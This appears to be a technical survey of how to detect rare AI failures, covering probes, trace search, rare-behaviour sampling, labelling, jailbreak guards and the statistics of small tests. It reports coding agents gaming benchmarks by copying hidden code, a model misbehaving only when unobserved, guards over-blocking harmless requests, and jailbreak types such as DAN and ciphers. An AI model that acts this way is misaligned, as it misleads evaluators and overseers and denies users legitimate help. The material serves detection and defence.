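When a probe is trained on a single kind of example, instruction-following is not much harder to learn than the other targets. The probe made half of its eventual gain on that kind from about 11 generated conversations, compared with about 7 for the other targets. The targets differ mainly in how much training on one kind helps a probe recognise another. A medical transcript helps a probe recognise high stakes in a tool call, but examples of an assistant refusing a harmless request do little to help it recognise an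 assistant that keeps answering from an old document after the user has supplied a new one. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction-following and the other targets to this lack of transfer (66% when the training conversations were real). The choice of generator, probe model and prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in how many examples a probe needed.

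A developer can estimate the effect from generated data alone. If T is the AUROC in the last column and K is the number of kinds, the mixed training set has to be larger than a set for one kind by a factor of roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, examples of each kind cover all the others, so R is 1. If T is 0.5, which is chance, every kind needs its own examples, so R equals K. For ten kinds of jailbreak and a T of 0.6, R is 8.2. On real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds.

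A developer with few confirmed cases would probably need more conversations than these numbers. Checkervarty decided when to stop training using between 290 and 1,908 separate labelled conversations per target, drawn from the same sources as the tests, and a developer with ten positives has no such set. The comparison between targets should be more reliable than the numbers themselves, since it held across all four probe models.

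Generating more synthetic data also cannot make up for a lack of realism. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Having a language model write the generator's prompts from real samples raised the AUROC by up to 0.23. A few confirmed cases may therefore be more useful for writing the generator's prompts than as extra training examples. Still, a generator mostly produces the kinds of failure that the developer thought to describe.

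### Searching records for unusual behaviour

A developer who cannot describe a failure may still be able to find it by comparing groups of agents, because some ways of cheating appear in only one model or on only one benchmark. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that searches for actions common in one group and uncommon in the rest.

The tool divides each trace into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out file names and other details, so that two agents doing the same thing in different programs get similar text. The tool then converts the summaries into embeddings, places them on a two-dimensional map and computes, for each group g and point p on the map,

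Δ(p) = f_g(p) − the average of f at p over the other groups

where f_g(p) is the density of the group's actions around p. Reviewers start with an action from a region where Δ is high. The tool picks each later action by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already picked, so reviewers don't keep reading near-copies of the same thing.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a software library. The library's version history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A judge might not have caught this copying. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar trick on another benchmark, the model classified the command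 as routine and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

The next table gives the average number of actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case.

| Benchmark | Random order | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 91 | 4 | 62 |
| SWE-bench | 29 | 3 | 4 |

Reading in Hodoscope's order cut the effort by a factor of 6 to 23. The comparison between groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the tasks only by cheating and 1.1% of the actions were misbehaviour.

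These savings apply to the group that contained the misbehaviour. A reviewer comparing five models would not know which one had misbehaved and would have to read the top of each list, so the real saving is smaller. The count also covers only the search for the first case, while a developer training a detector wants many different ones. A behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and comparing groups will not reveal one that is equally common in all of them. Hodoscope is therefore better at discovering a new kind of failure than at collecting examples of a very rare one.

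Zhong and colleagues also added six of the actions they found to judges' prompts. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. The share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4-mini caught at a 5% false-positive rate also fell, from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led the stronger judge to flag a narrower range of cheating, so developers should test whether newly found cases improve a judge's prompt before relying on them.

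### Sampling a model until it misbehaves

When the failure is something the model itself does, the developer can run the model repeatedly and keep the responses that show it. If each response shows the behaviour with probability p, finding one positive example takes 1/p responses on average. At one in 100,000, finding ten takes about a million responses, and the developer needs a way to check each one.

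A quick way to get more positive examples is to alter the model or its prompt so that the behaviour becomes common, but these examples are useful only if they resemble the ones the unaltered model would produce. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built *PosteriorBench* to measure how well such methods work. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used simple text patterns to find behaviours such as swearing or including a Chinese character. The benchmark has 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten.

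To pass, a method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses while using no more than twice the normal compute per response. That is at most 20 model runs per positive, instead of as many as 100,000. Xun and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how far the method's positives were from the natural ones. They separately counted the model runs needed to set up each method.

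No method both used little compute and produced examples close to the natural distribution, so the benchmark does not give a factor by which a developer can cut sampling. Choosing a good system prompt or adding a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction, took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs and remained far from the natural distribution. Fine-tuning the model on natural positives caught up after about a million runs and kept improving, but it needs many of the examples it is supposed to supply.

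One prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the original model swore in about 1 of every 18,000 answers. In the samples Xun and colleagues printed, it swore in the middle of trying to define the phrase. But the system prompt that ranked best made the model insult the user, and steering produced gibberish. A probe trained on positives produced in these ways could learn to detect insults or gibberish and miss the behaviour the developer cares about.

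The methods worked less well on more serious behaviours. Xun and colleagues also used a language-model judge to find responses that encouraged suicide, which the small model produced less than once in a thousand times. A direct instruction never raised the rate to 10%, and every method matched the natural responses less closely than on the main benchmark. The match was worse partly because the responses were longer, which by itself increases the divergence.

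### Asking people to label more cases

Labelling a random sample of traffic avoids the biases of generators and searches, but people miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied it by having labellers sort pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. A person looking for rare misuse in thousands of harmless conversations is in a similar position.

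In an earlier laboratory experiment that they reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the pictures showed blast cells missed 51.1% of them. Adding labellers made this worse. If each person independently spots a positive with probability q, a majority of three spots it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. At 48.9%, the majority's chance is 48.4%, and it falls further as the group grows.

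In the field experiment, 290 people took part in contests on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical data for prizes. Labellers got feedback on the third of the pictures that had known answers. Blast cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled pictures. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blast cells among the feedback pictures (20% or 50%) and whether labellers answered yes or no or gave a probability.

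Balanced feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms, even though the unlabelled pictures were the same. When feedback was unbalanced, asking for probabilities also helped. Nine people's yes-or-no votes missed 28% of blast cells, while the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer.

The lowest miss rate with unbalanced feedback came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. Epping and colleagues used the pictures with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in the formula

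ln(q/(1 − q)) = α·ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where p is the original probability and q the corrected one. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a group average of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a miss into a hit. Correcting each person's answers was not enough, and the group still missed about 55%. Correcting the group's average as well reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other pictures.

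The labels also affected the detector. An image classifier trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blast cells, nearly as many as the voters did. The classifier trained on the corrected averages had the lowest miss rate among those trained on labels from people who got unbalanced feedback.

Both remedies require known positives. The feedback set contained 116 different blast cells, but a team with ten confirmed jailbreaks would soon be showing its labellers the same ones again. Synthetic jailbreaks could provide more examples, though labellers might learn to recognize the generator's style. Asking labellers for probabilities requires no known positives, so it is the easiest change to adopt. The team can also use an existing detector to select conversations for labelling. This raises the share of positives labellers see, but it again leaves out the kinds of positives the detector misses.

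### Learning from cases reported after release

The remaining source of positive examples is the system's own use. The method for turning a few reported cases into an updated detector comes from *Rapid Response*, a paper on jailbreaks by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They assumed that a provider cannot block every jailbreak in advance but can recognise a successful one afterwards and react.

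Peng and colleagues started with one observed example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model made 1,000 attempts per type to write jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned Llama-Guard-2, a model that screens prompts, on the results and on harmless queries. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by 99.6% for new jailbreaks of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions. For example, the observed cipher attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

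Much of the guard's success came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it on repeated copies of the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks got through, compared with 1.3% with the full set of variants. A method that used a language model to write text-matching rules did well on the original attack types but much worse on the altered ones.

The updated guard flags harmless queries only slightly more often than before. However, Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and they took the harmless training and test queries from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how the guard handles unusual but harmless prompts. The benchmark also doesn't separately test whether the guard still catches the plainly worded harmful requests it caught before. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits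 misuse in which each failure does limited damage. The update comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

With *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), nobody has to notice the first case. The researchers trained a small guard model on plainly worded prompts and measured how far each new prompt's embedding was from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one. A prompt farther from both than 99% of the training prompts triggers an update to a small set of added weights.

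The trigger caught about 95% of 1,050 jailbreaks spanning ten types. Its reported precision of 96.8% implies that it also fired on roughly 33 of 954 ordinary prompts. The guard then learned from one jailbreak at a time and reached its best performance on a new type after a median of two examples, though some types needed up to 38.

The guard's F1 score on the ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% after the updates. However, 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful, and under the usual definition a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 80% on the same set. Because the updates used only real jailbreaks, the test does not measure the effect of updating the guard on a harmless prompt that set off the trigger by mistake. The harmless test prompts were also plainly worded, so a guard that had learned to block any text in Base64, a common way of encoding data, would have done very well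 on this test but blocked harmless requests from programmers in practice.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adapts a guard without retraining it. Users report the guard's mistakes, including requests it wrongly blocked, and once a day a language model turns the new reports into written rules. The system then puts the relevant rules in the guard's prompt. A general rule might be that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. When similar cases have different correct answers, the system adds narrower rules for them.

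A general rule takes effect only after enough reports support it. If n reports agree with a rule and none contradicts it, its confidence is

0.05^(1/(n + 1))

and the guard uses the rule once this reaches 0.55. Four reports give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five. With one contradicting report it needs about seven. The check is weaker than it looks, because all the reports from one day form a single group. A report counts in a new rule's favour if its corrected answer matches the rule's, even if it concerns a different subject.

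In simulations on three benchmarks, LiSA raised the average F1 score from 0.818 to 0.962. When 20% of the reports had the wrong answer, the score was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence check. Kim and colleagues measured these scores on held-out cases after each daily update, so the new rules improved overall performance, but their main results combine misses and false alarms in one score. The simulations used streams of 50 or 60 requests a day and assumed that users reported every mistake, but real users would report far fewer.

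The closest thing to evidence from live use comes from a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how it updates a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff have to confirm each new threat before an update starts, and they supply at least 30 examples of it. Some threats come from customers, security exercises or published research. The system also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that lie far from all the training data.

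Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful subject such as gambling, the harmless examples are all about the same subject, so the guard cannot tell them from the harmful ones by topic alone. The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard from scratch on the data from all rounds so far. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

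Updating the guard reduced false alarms on both threats for which Ming and colleagues report false alarms as well as misses. For gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%. For role-play jailbreaks, the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 67% to 1.7%, and recall changed little. When Ming and colleagues updated the guard using only the hard examples, it blocked 8.8% of harmless gambling requests instead of 1.5%.

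The guard also kept its earlier abilities. After six rounds, its F1 score on the first new threat was 96.2%, compared with 96.7% just after it had learned that threat. Its score rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other. A new version goes into use only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The false-alarm figures come from test sets built around each threat, not from all of a customer's traffic.

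Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its trigger never fired on two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text, and its F1 scores on them were 19% and 70%. Sangfor's own system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in that language. It also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not learn from an attack spread over a long conversation.

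### Cases that none of these sources supply

Most of these procedures need someone to recognise the failure first. Generating examples requires a description of the failure, sampling requires a way to check for it, and reporting requires someone to notice it. Hodoscope and Sangfor's clustering can work without a description, but only when a failure happens often enough to form a cluster.

All of these methods miss a rare failure that looks ordinary and that nobody has described. Suppose a coding agent, in a few sessions out of several million, adds a subtle security flaw to a program that passes all its tests. The sessions are too few to form a cluster, the users are satisfied, and a labeller who drew one of the sessions would see what looked like a normal edit.

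Unreported jailbreaks are also missing if their prompts look too normal to trigger an update. Red-teamers may invent similar ones, but the developer cannot tell how close these are to the unreported jailbreaks.

Sampling will also miss a model that behaves badly only when it expects not to be caught, unless the test conditions convince it that it won't be. Collecting more responses under the same conditions won't help if the probability of the behaviour there is zero.

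## Designing and reading N-shot tests

Every confirmed case that a developer uses for training is one fewer for testing. An N-shot test uses a small collection efficiently by treating a known kind of failure as if it were new and measuring how well the detector finds it after seeing N examples.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has 300 confirmed jailbreaks of six types, 50 of each. A test on cipher jailbreaks could go like this:

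1. Remove all 50 cipher jailbreaks from the data used to train the encoder and choose its settings.
2. Set aside 30 of them as the query set, along with several thousand normal conversations that play no other part in the test.
3. Draw N of the remaining 20 at random as the support set, and train the detector on them or store them as references.
4. Score the query set and record the recall at a fixed false-positive rate.
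5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many random draws, with N at 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10.
6. Repeat everything for the other five types.

The developer then plots recall against N, with one line per type and a band showing the spread across draws. The query set should stay the same for every N, because otherwise a change in recall could come from a change in the test cases. The point at N = 0 shows how well the detector would catch a new type before the developer has any examples of it.

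The standard procedure in image recognition also draws the classes at random. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives it as an algorithm. After T draws, the procedure reports the mean accuracy with a 95% interval of ±1.96·σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation across draws. The interval shrinks as T grows, even though the draws reuse the same images. For example, one set of texture photographs had 840 images and each draw used 100, so at most eight draws could use entirely different images. With 600 draws, the average image appeared about 71 times, and the reported accuracy was 79.6% ± 0.5. When Lafargue and colleagues used each image at most once, the result was 84.0% ± 4.5.

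The jailbreak test has the same limitation. There are 15,504 ways to draw five support cases from the pool of 20, but every draw uses that same pool and the same 30 query cases. Extra draws show how much the choice of support set matters, but not how the detector would do on other cipher jailbreaks.

### Choices that change the result

The choice of what to hold out can matter more than the choice of detector. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on a random four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time lowered the AUROC to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, but accuracy on single datasets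 also fell, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

With a random split, a probe can succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

Holding out one dataset may still leave similar ones in training. The probe caught 71.1% of plainly harmful requests when Fomin held out one of the two datasets of such requests, and 44.6% when Fomin held out both. Results also vary between datasets in the same category. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests, so holding out only AdvBench would have made the probe look far too good.

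Near-copies on both sides of a split cause a similar problem. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a prompt injection filter, warns that treating near-copies as independent overstates precision and leaks information from training to test. The remedy is to group each original with its variants and keep each group on one side of the split. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) does this for injections that wait for a trigger, each of which is paired with a nearly identical version without one. No pair is divided between the 31,998 training examples and the 8,002 test examples. In an N-shot test, synthetic variants of a query case should likewise be kept out of the support set.

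Drawing the N examples at random is realistic only if the developer's first cases will be typical of their kind, and confirmed cases often aren't. If the cases have dates, the developer can use the earliest N as the support set and later ones as the query set, which is closer to practice.

A developer with only five positives has none to spare for tuning, so the test should use settings, such as the probe layer and the threshold, that were chosen on other kinds of failure and then frozen. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, fitted its thresholds and other parameters on separate sets of 2,000 and 1,000 examples, then froze them before scoring 47,611 test cases. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise tuning a separate threshold for each benchmark and apply a single threshold to all 16 of theirs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets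 its 1% false-positive threshold on the same harmless examples that it then scores, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors because a provider would have to choose the threshold in advance.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a better measure to plot against N than precision, because precision depends on the mix of cases in the query set. In *From Detection to Decision*, 88% of the test cases are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have 88% precision.

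### Averages and bad draws

A developer with five confirmed cases has one support set, and it may be a bad one. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (Fu, Cao and Wu, 2022) reports 500 draws of a test in which a method had to distinguish five kinds of image, given one example of each. The mean accuracy was 68.96%, with a 95% interval from 68.07% to 69.85%. The worst draw scored 37.33% and the best close to 100%. The interval describes only the uncertainty in the mean. Accuracy varied much more between single draws, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

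The method with the best mean may not have the best worst result. Of two methods that Fu and colleagues compared, the one with a mean 3.64 points lower did slightly better on its worst draw. The worst result also tends to fall as the number of draws grows, so a report should state how many draws were made or give a low percentile, such as the accuracy that 90% of draws exceed. In Fu and colleagues' test, the spread reflects which classes were drawn as well as which examples. Holding out one type of failure at a time separates these two sources of variation.

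When comparing two detectors, the developer should test both on the same draws. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' scores on the same draws, because a hard draw for one was often hard for the other. If both methods' scores vary equally, the interval for their difference is then about 57% as wide as with independent draws (√(1 − 0.675)). Pairing can even reverse a conclusion, as it did on a set of traffic signs where one method looked significantly worse than another by the usual intervals but significantly better in the paired test.

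### What ten test positives can show

If a detector's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n test positives is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector catches all ten positives in a test, the 95% one-sided upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, so it may still miss about a quarter of later cases. The table gives the same bound for other test sizes.

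| Test positives, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

One miss in ten examples raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 26% to 39%. The smallest test sets used for TripletAD had 9 to 29 anomalies. Even detecting every anomaly would have ruled out only miss rates above 28% with 9 anomalies, or above 10% with 29.

These bounds assume the test cases are independent. If 100 test positives are ten jailbreaks with ten variants each, and the variants of each jailbreak are either all caught or all missed, catching all 100 gives a bound of 26% on the miss rate rather than 3%.

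The same formula applies to false alarms. When a large number n of negatives produces no false alarms, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3/n, so showing a false-positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives with no alarm. If one of them sets off the detector, the developer needs about 4,700 negatives in total to support the same claim. Negatives are easy to collect, so developers have little reason to test on only a few hundred.

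### Setting a threshold from five positives

Suppose five known positives score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.35. A developer who wants to catch 80% of positives sets the threshold at 0.62, which four of the five reach. If the fourth case had scored 0.40, the threshold would have been 0.40 and the detector might have raised many more false alarms. The three highest scores don't affect the threshold as long as they stay above the fourth.

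Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, shows how unreliable this threshold is. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that when the threshold is set at the k-th highest score among n randomly drawn positives, its true recall follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The detector's quality does not affect this distribution. When the threshold is set to catch four of five positives, the mean true recall is 67%, and 90% of such thresholds have a true recall between 34% and 92%. Only about one in four reaches the intended 80%.

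Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that the usual guarantees hold only on average over many calibration sets, so they are of little use to somebody with one small set. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a predictor with a 90% coverage target needs about 1,000 calibration examples for its true coverage to usually fall between 88% and 92%.

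A developer can instead ask for a threshold that probably meets the target. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) describes a method that needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) examples, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. At 95% confidence, the method needs 14 positive examples for a recall of at least 80% and 59 for a recall of at least 95%. With only that many examples, the threshold has to be at or below the lowest score among them.

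With fewer positives, it is better to set the threshold from negatives and accept whatever recall results. If a developer aims to flag 1% of normal cases and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 of them, the true false-positive rate will exceed 1% about 46% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in simulations that thresholds chosen this way fail to keep the error below its limit. Using the fifth-highest score instead reduces the chance of exceeding 1% to about 3%.

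### Leaving out one type of jailbreak at a time

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested whether a detector trained on some jailbreak strategies could recognise another. They had 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to tell them apart. Over 30 runs with random splits, the detector had a mean AUROC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of jailbreaks.

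They then removed one type of jailbreak from training and tested on that type. The table includes the number of prompts of each type in their labelled set.

| Type left out of training | Labelled prompts | AUROC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 112 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |
| "Sudo mode" (unrestricted access) | 22 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 34 | 0.99 | 4% |
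| Moral argument for breaking the rules | 10 | 0.99 | 8% |

The detector saw no examples of the type it had to find, so this is a test at N = 0 and doesn't show how much adding one or five examples would help. It learned from over a thousand jailbreaks of other types, far more than most developers would have for a rare failure.

The types also overlap more than the design suggests. The superior-model, sudo-mode and simulation prompts all belong to a group that Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, so when one was held out, the other two remained in training. Classifiers with a little over 80% accuracy assigned types to most of the jailbreaks, so some prompts of the held-out type probably stayed in training under another label. The types also share vocabulary, and the most common keywords include "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak persona.

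Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the detector is more likely to miss more distinct strategies. That is plausible, but their evidence is one type out of five, and they don't say how many test prompts it had. If the 8% miss rate came from two misses in 25 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 23%. With 20 misses in 250, the upper limit would be about 11%.

### Meta-learning across spam, fake news and hate speech

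Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (Singla, Singla et al., 2025) applied it to detecting spam text messages, false posts about COVID-19 and hateful tweets. Each training task gave the network five anomalies and some normal texts, from which it computed a prototype for each class. To discourage the network from relying on features of a single domain, a quarter of the tasks took their anomalies from a different domain than the normal texts, such as spam among tweets.

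The table gives the AUROC on the three test sets. For the last row, Singla and colleagues left the tested domain out of meta-training and then adapted the network to a few examples from that domain.

| Method | Spam | Fake news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned classifier | 0.927 | 0.764 | 0.821 |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.854 |
| Prototypes, some tasks with mixed domains | 0.972 | 0.853 | 0.901 |
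| Same, tested domain left out | about 0.95 | about 0.85 | about 0.86 |

The first three rows are not few-shot results, because Singla and colleagues computed the prototypes at test time from all the training anomalies (144 for spam, 53 for fake news and 124 for hate speech), and the network had already trained on the same domains. Only the last row tests the method on a new kind of case, and there it beats ordinary fine-tuning by about 0.02 to 0.09. They do not say how many examples they used for adaptation. In the abstract they promise an analysis of the number of examples, but the results include no curve showing its effect.

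The standard deviations, between 0.005 and 0.04, come from five training runs on the same anomalies. They don't include the variation from using a different handful of examples. About 20% of cases in each of the three test sets were anomalies, so the reported precision would not carry over to data where anomalies are rarer.

The fake-news figures also leave the source of the test set unclear. The dataset has 1,173 posts and the training set has 1,173, 53 of them fake, yet there is also a test set of 250 posts, 50 of them fake. Singla and colleagues say they kept test data out of training, but by these counts the test posts must have either overlapped with the training posts or come from another source.

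### Images from unseen generators

The clearest curve comes from image detection. In *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained prototypical networks to classify images by source, with one class for each AI generator and one for real photographs. They left one generator out of training at a time and tested whether the network could tell its images from real ones, where guessing would score about 50%.

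With no examples, the detector compared each image with the classes it had trained on and called it fake if the nearest class was a generator. With ten, it used the average of ten images from the new generator and the average of ten real photographs. The last column gives the average accuracy, also with ten examples, of the five networks whose training data included the generator.

| Generator | 0 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, generator seen in training |
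|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 75.1% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| GLIDE | 93.9% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| ADM | 74.1% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | 88.0% | 88.8% | 96.5% |
| VQDM | 69.1% | 76.2% | 98.1% |
| BigGAN | 62.1% | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| Average | 77.1% | 84.1% | 94.6% |

Ten examples raised average accuracy by 7 points, but the gain ranged from less than 1 point for Stable Diffusion to 20 for BigGAN. Wu and colleagues emphasise a lead of 11.6 points over the best earlier method, which had no examples of the new generator. Without examples, their method led by 4.6 points.

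They also varied N for ADM. Accuracy was 74.1% with no examples, 62.6% with one, 79.2% with ten and 81.7% with 200. One example was probably worse than none because the one-shot test also represents real photographs by a single image, whereas the zero-shot detector averaged 1,024 of them. A developer with one confirmed failure still has thousands of normal cases, so a test for rare failures should vary N only for positives and supply all the negatives the developer would have.

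Wu and colleagues chose ten examples after seeing these results, so their choice relied on information that a developer facing a new generator would not have. The table also doesn't show how much the accuracies vary across draws.

### Reading a curve for the next kind of failure

A curve like the one for ADM can help a developer decide what to collect. Going from ten examples to 200 added only 2.5 points, but including the generator in the training data brought accuracy to 97.9%. A detector with a curve like this would gain little from more references, but its accuracy might improve a lot if the encoder were retrained on the new kind, or on more kinds like it.

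Predicting performance on an unseen kind of case is harder, because the sample size that matters is the number of kinds tested rather than the number of cases. If the next kind is drawn at random from the same population as the K tested kinds, the chance that it will be harder than all of them is 1/(K + 1). That is 14% after testing six generators, 17% after five types of jailbreak and 25% after three domains of text. Testing more draws or more cases of the same kinds does not reduce this chance.

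Attackers also have reason to try whatever the detector handles worst, so the real risk is probably higher. The curve's points above N = 0 assume that somebody has recognised the new kind and confirmed N examples. Until then, only the point at N = 0 applies, and in Wu and colleagues' tests it ranged from 62.1% to 93.9% depending on the generator.

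## False alarms when cases are rare

An N-shot test measures a detector's recall and false-positive rate. A provider also needs to know how common the target cases are in its own traffic to work out how many alerts will be right.

### From recall to precision

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The detector flags a share πR of all cases correctly and a share (1 − π)F wrongly, so

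precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a provider screens a million sessions, of which 0.1% are positive, with a detector that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so analysts read about twelve alerts for every real case they find.

Raising recall barely improves precision. Catching all 1,000 positives would raise it only to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector can raise only 900 false alerts, a false-positive rate of 900 / 999,000, or about 0.09%. For 90% of them to be right, the rate has to be about 0.01%.

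The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. If P is the precision, then

P / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

If positives become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same number of true alerts per false one, and so the same precision. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated that precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 when prevalence drops from one half to one in a thousand and nothing else changes. Those figures fit a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, which would look reasonably good on a balanced test.

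It takes about 3,300 negative examples with no false alarms to rule out a false-positive rate above 0.09%, so a test with a few hundred cannot distinguish a precision of 8% from one of 50%.

### Why AUPRC moves and AUROC does not

Suppose a test set contains three positives. No negative outscores the top positive, 1% of negatives outscore the middle one, and 10% outscore the lowest. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these three shares, or 0.963. Adding more negatives of the same kind doesn't change these shares, so AUROC stays the same.

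AUPRC is the average precision at the three positives' scores, and precision depends on prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision at the top positive | At the middle positive | At the lowest positive | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The same detector can therefore have an AUPRC of 0.96 on one test set and 0.36 on another. Some of the fall in TripletAD's average AUPRC between 5% and 1% anomalies would have occurred even if the detector had ranked cases equally well at both rates.

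To compare test sets, a developer can recalculate precision at one chosen prevalence, using the recall and false-positive rate at each threshold. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes this for AUPRC and the F1 score. It amounts to multiplying every false alarm by

s = π / (1 − π) × (1 − π₀) / π₀

where π is the prevalence in the test set and π₀ the chosen one. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) rescales false-alarm counts in this way to compare a warning system on two collections of intensive care records. AUROC needs no correction, but a developer can apply the precision formula to any point on the curve behind it.

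The correction also magnifies chance differences in the number of false alarms. Correcting from a balanced test set to 0.1% prevalence gives s = 999. If a detector catches 450 of 500 positives and raises no false alarms on 500 negatives, its corrected precision is 100%. With one false alarm it is 31%, and with two it is 18%. The correction assumes that only the class proportions differ between the test set and live traffic, so it does not account for other kinds of positives or negatives in live traffic.

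### The argument against AUPRC by default

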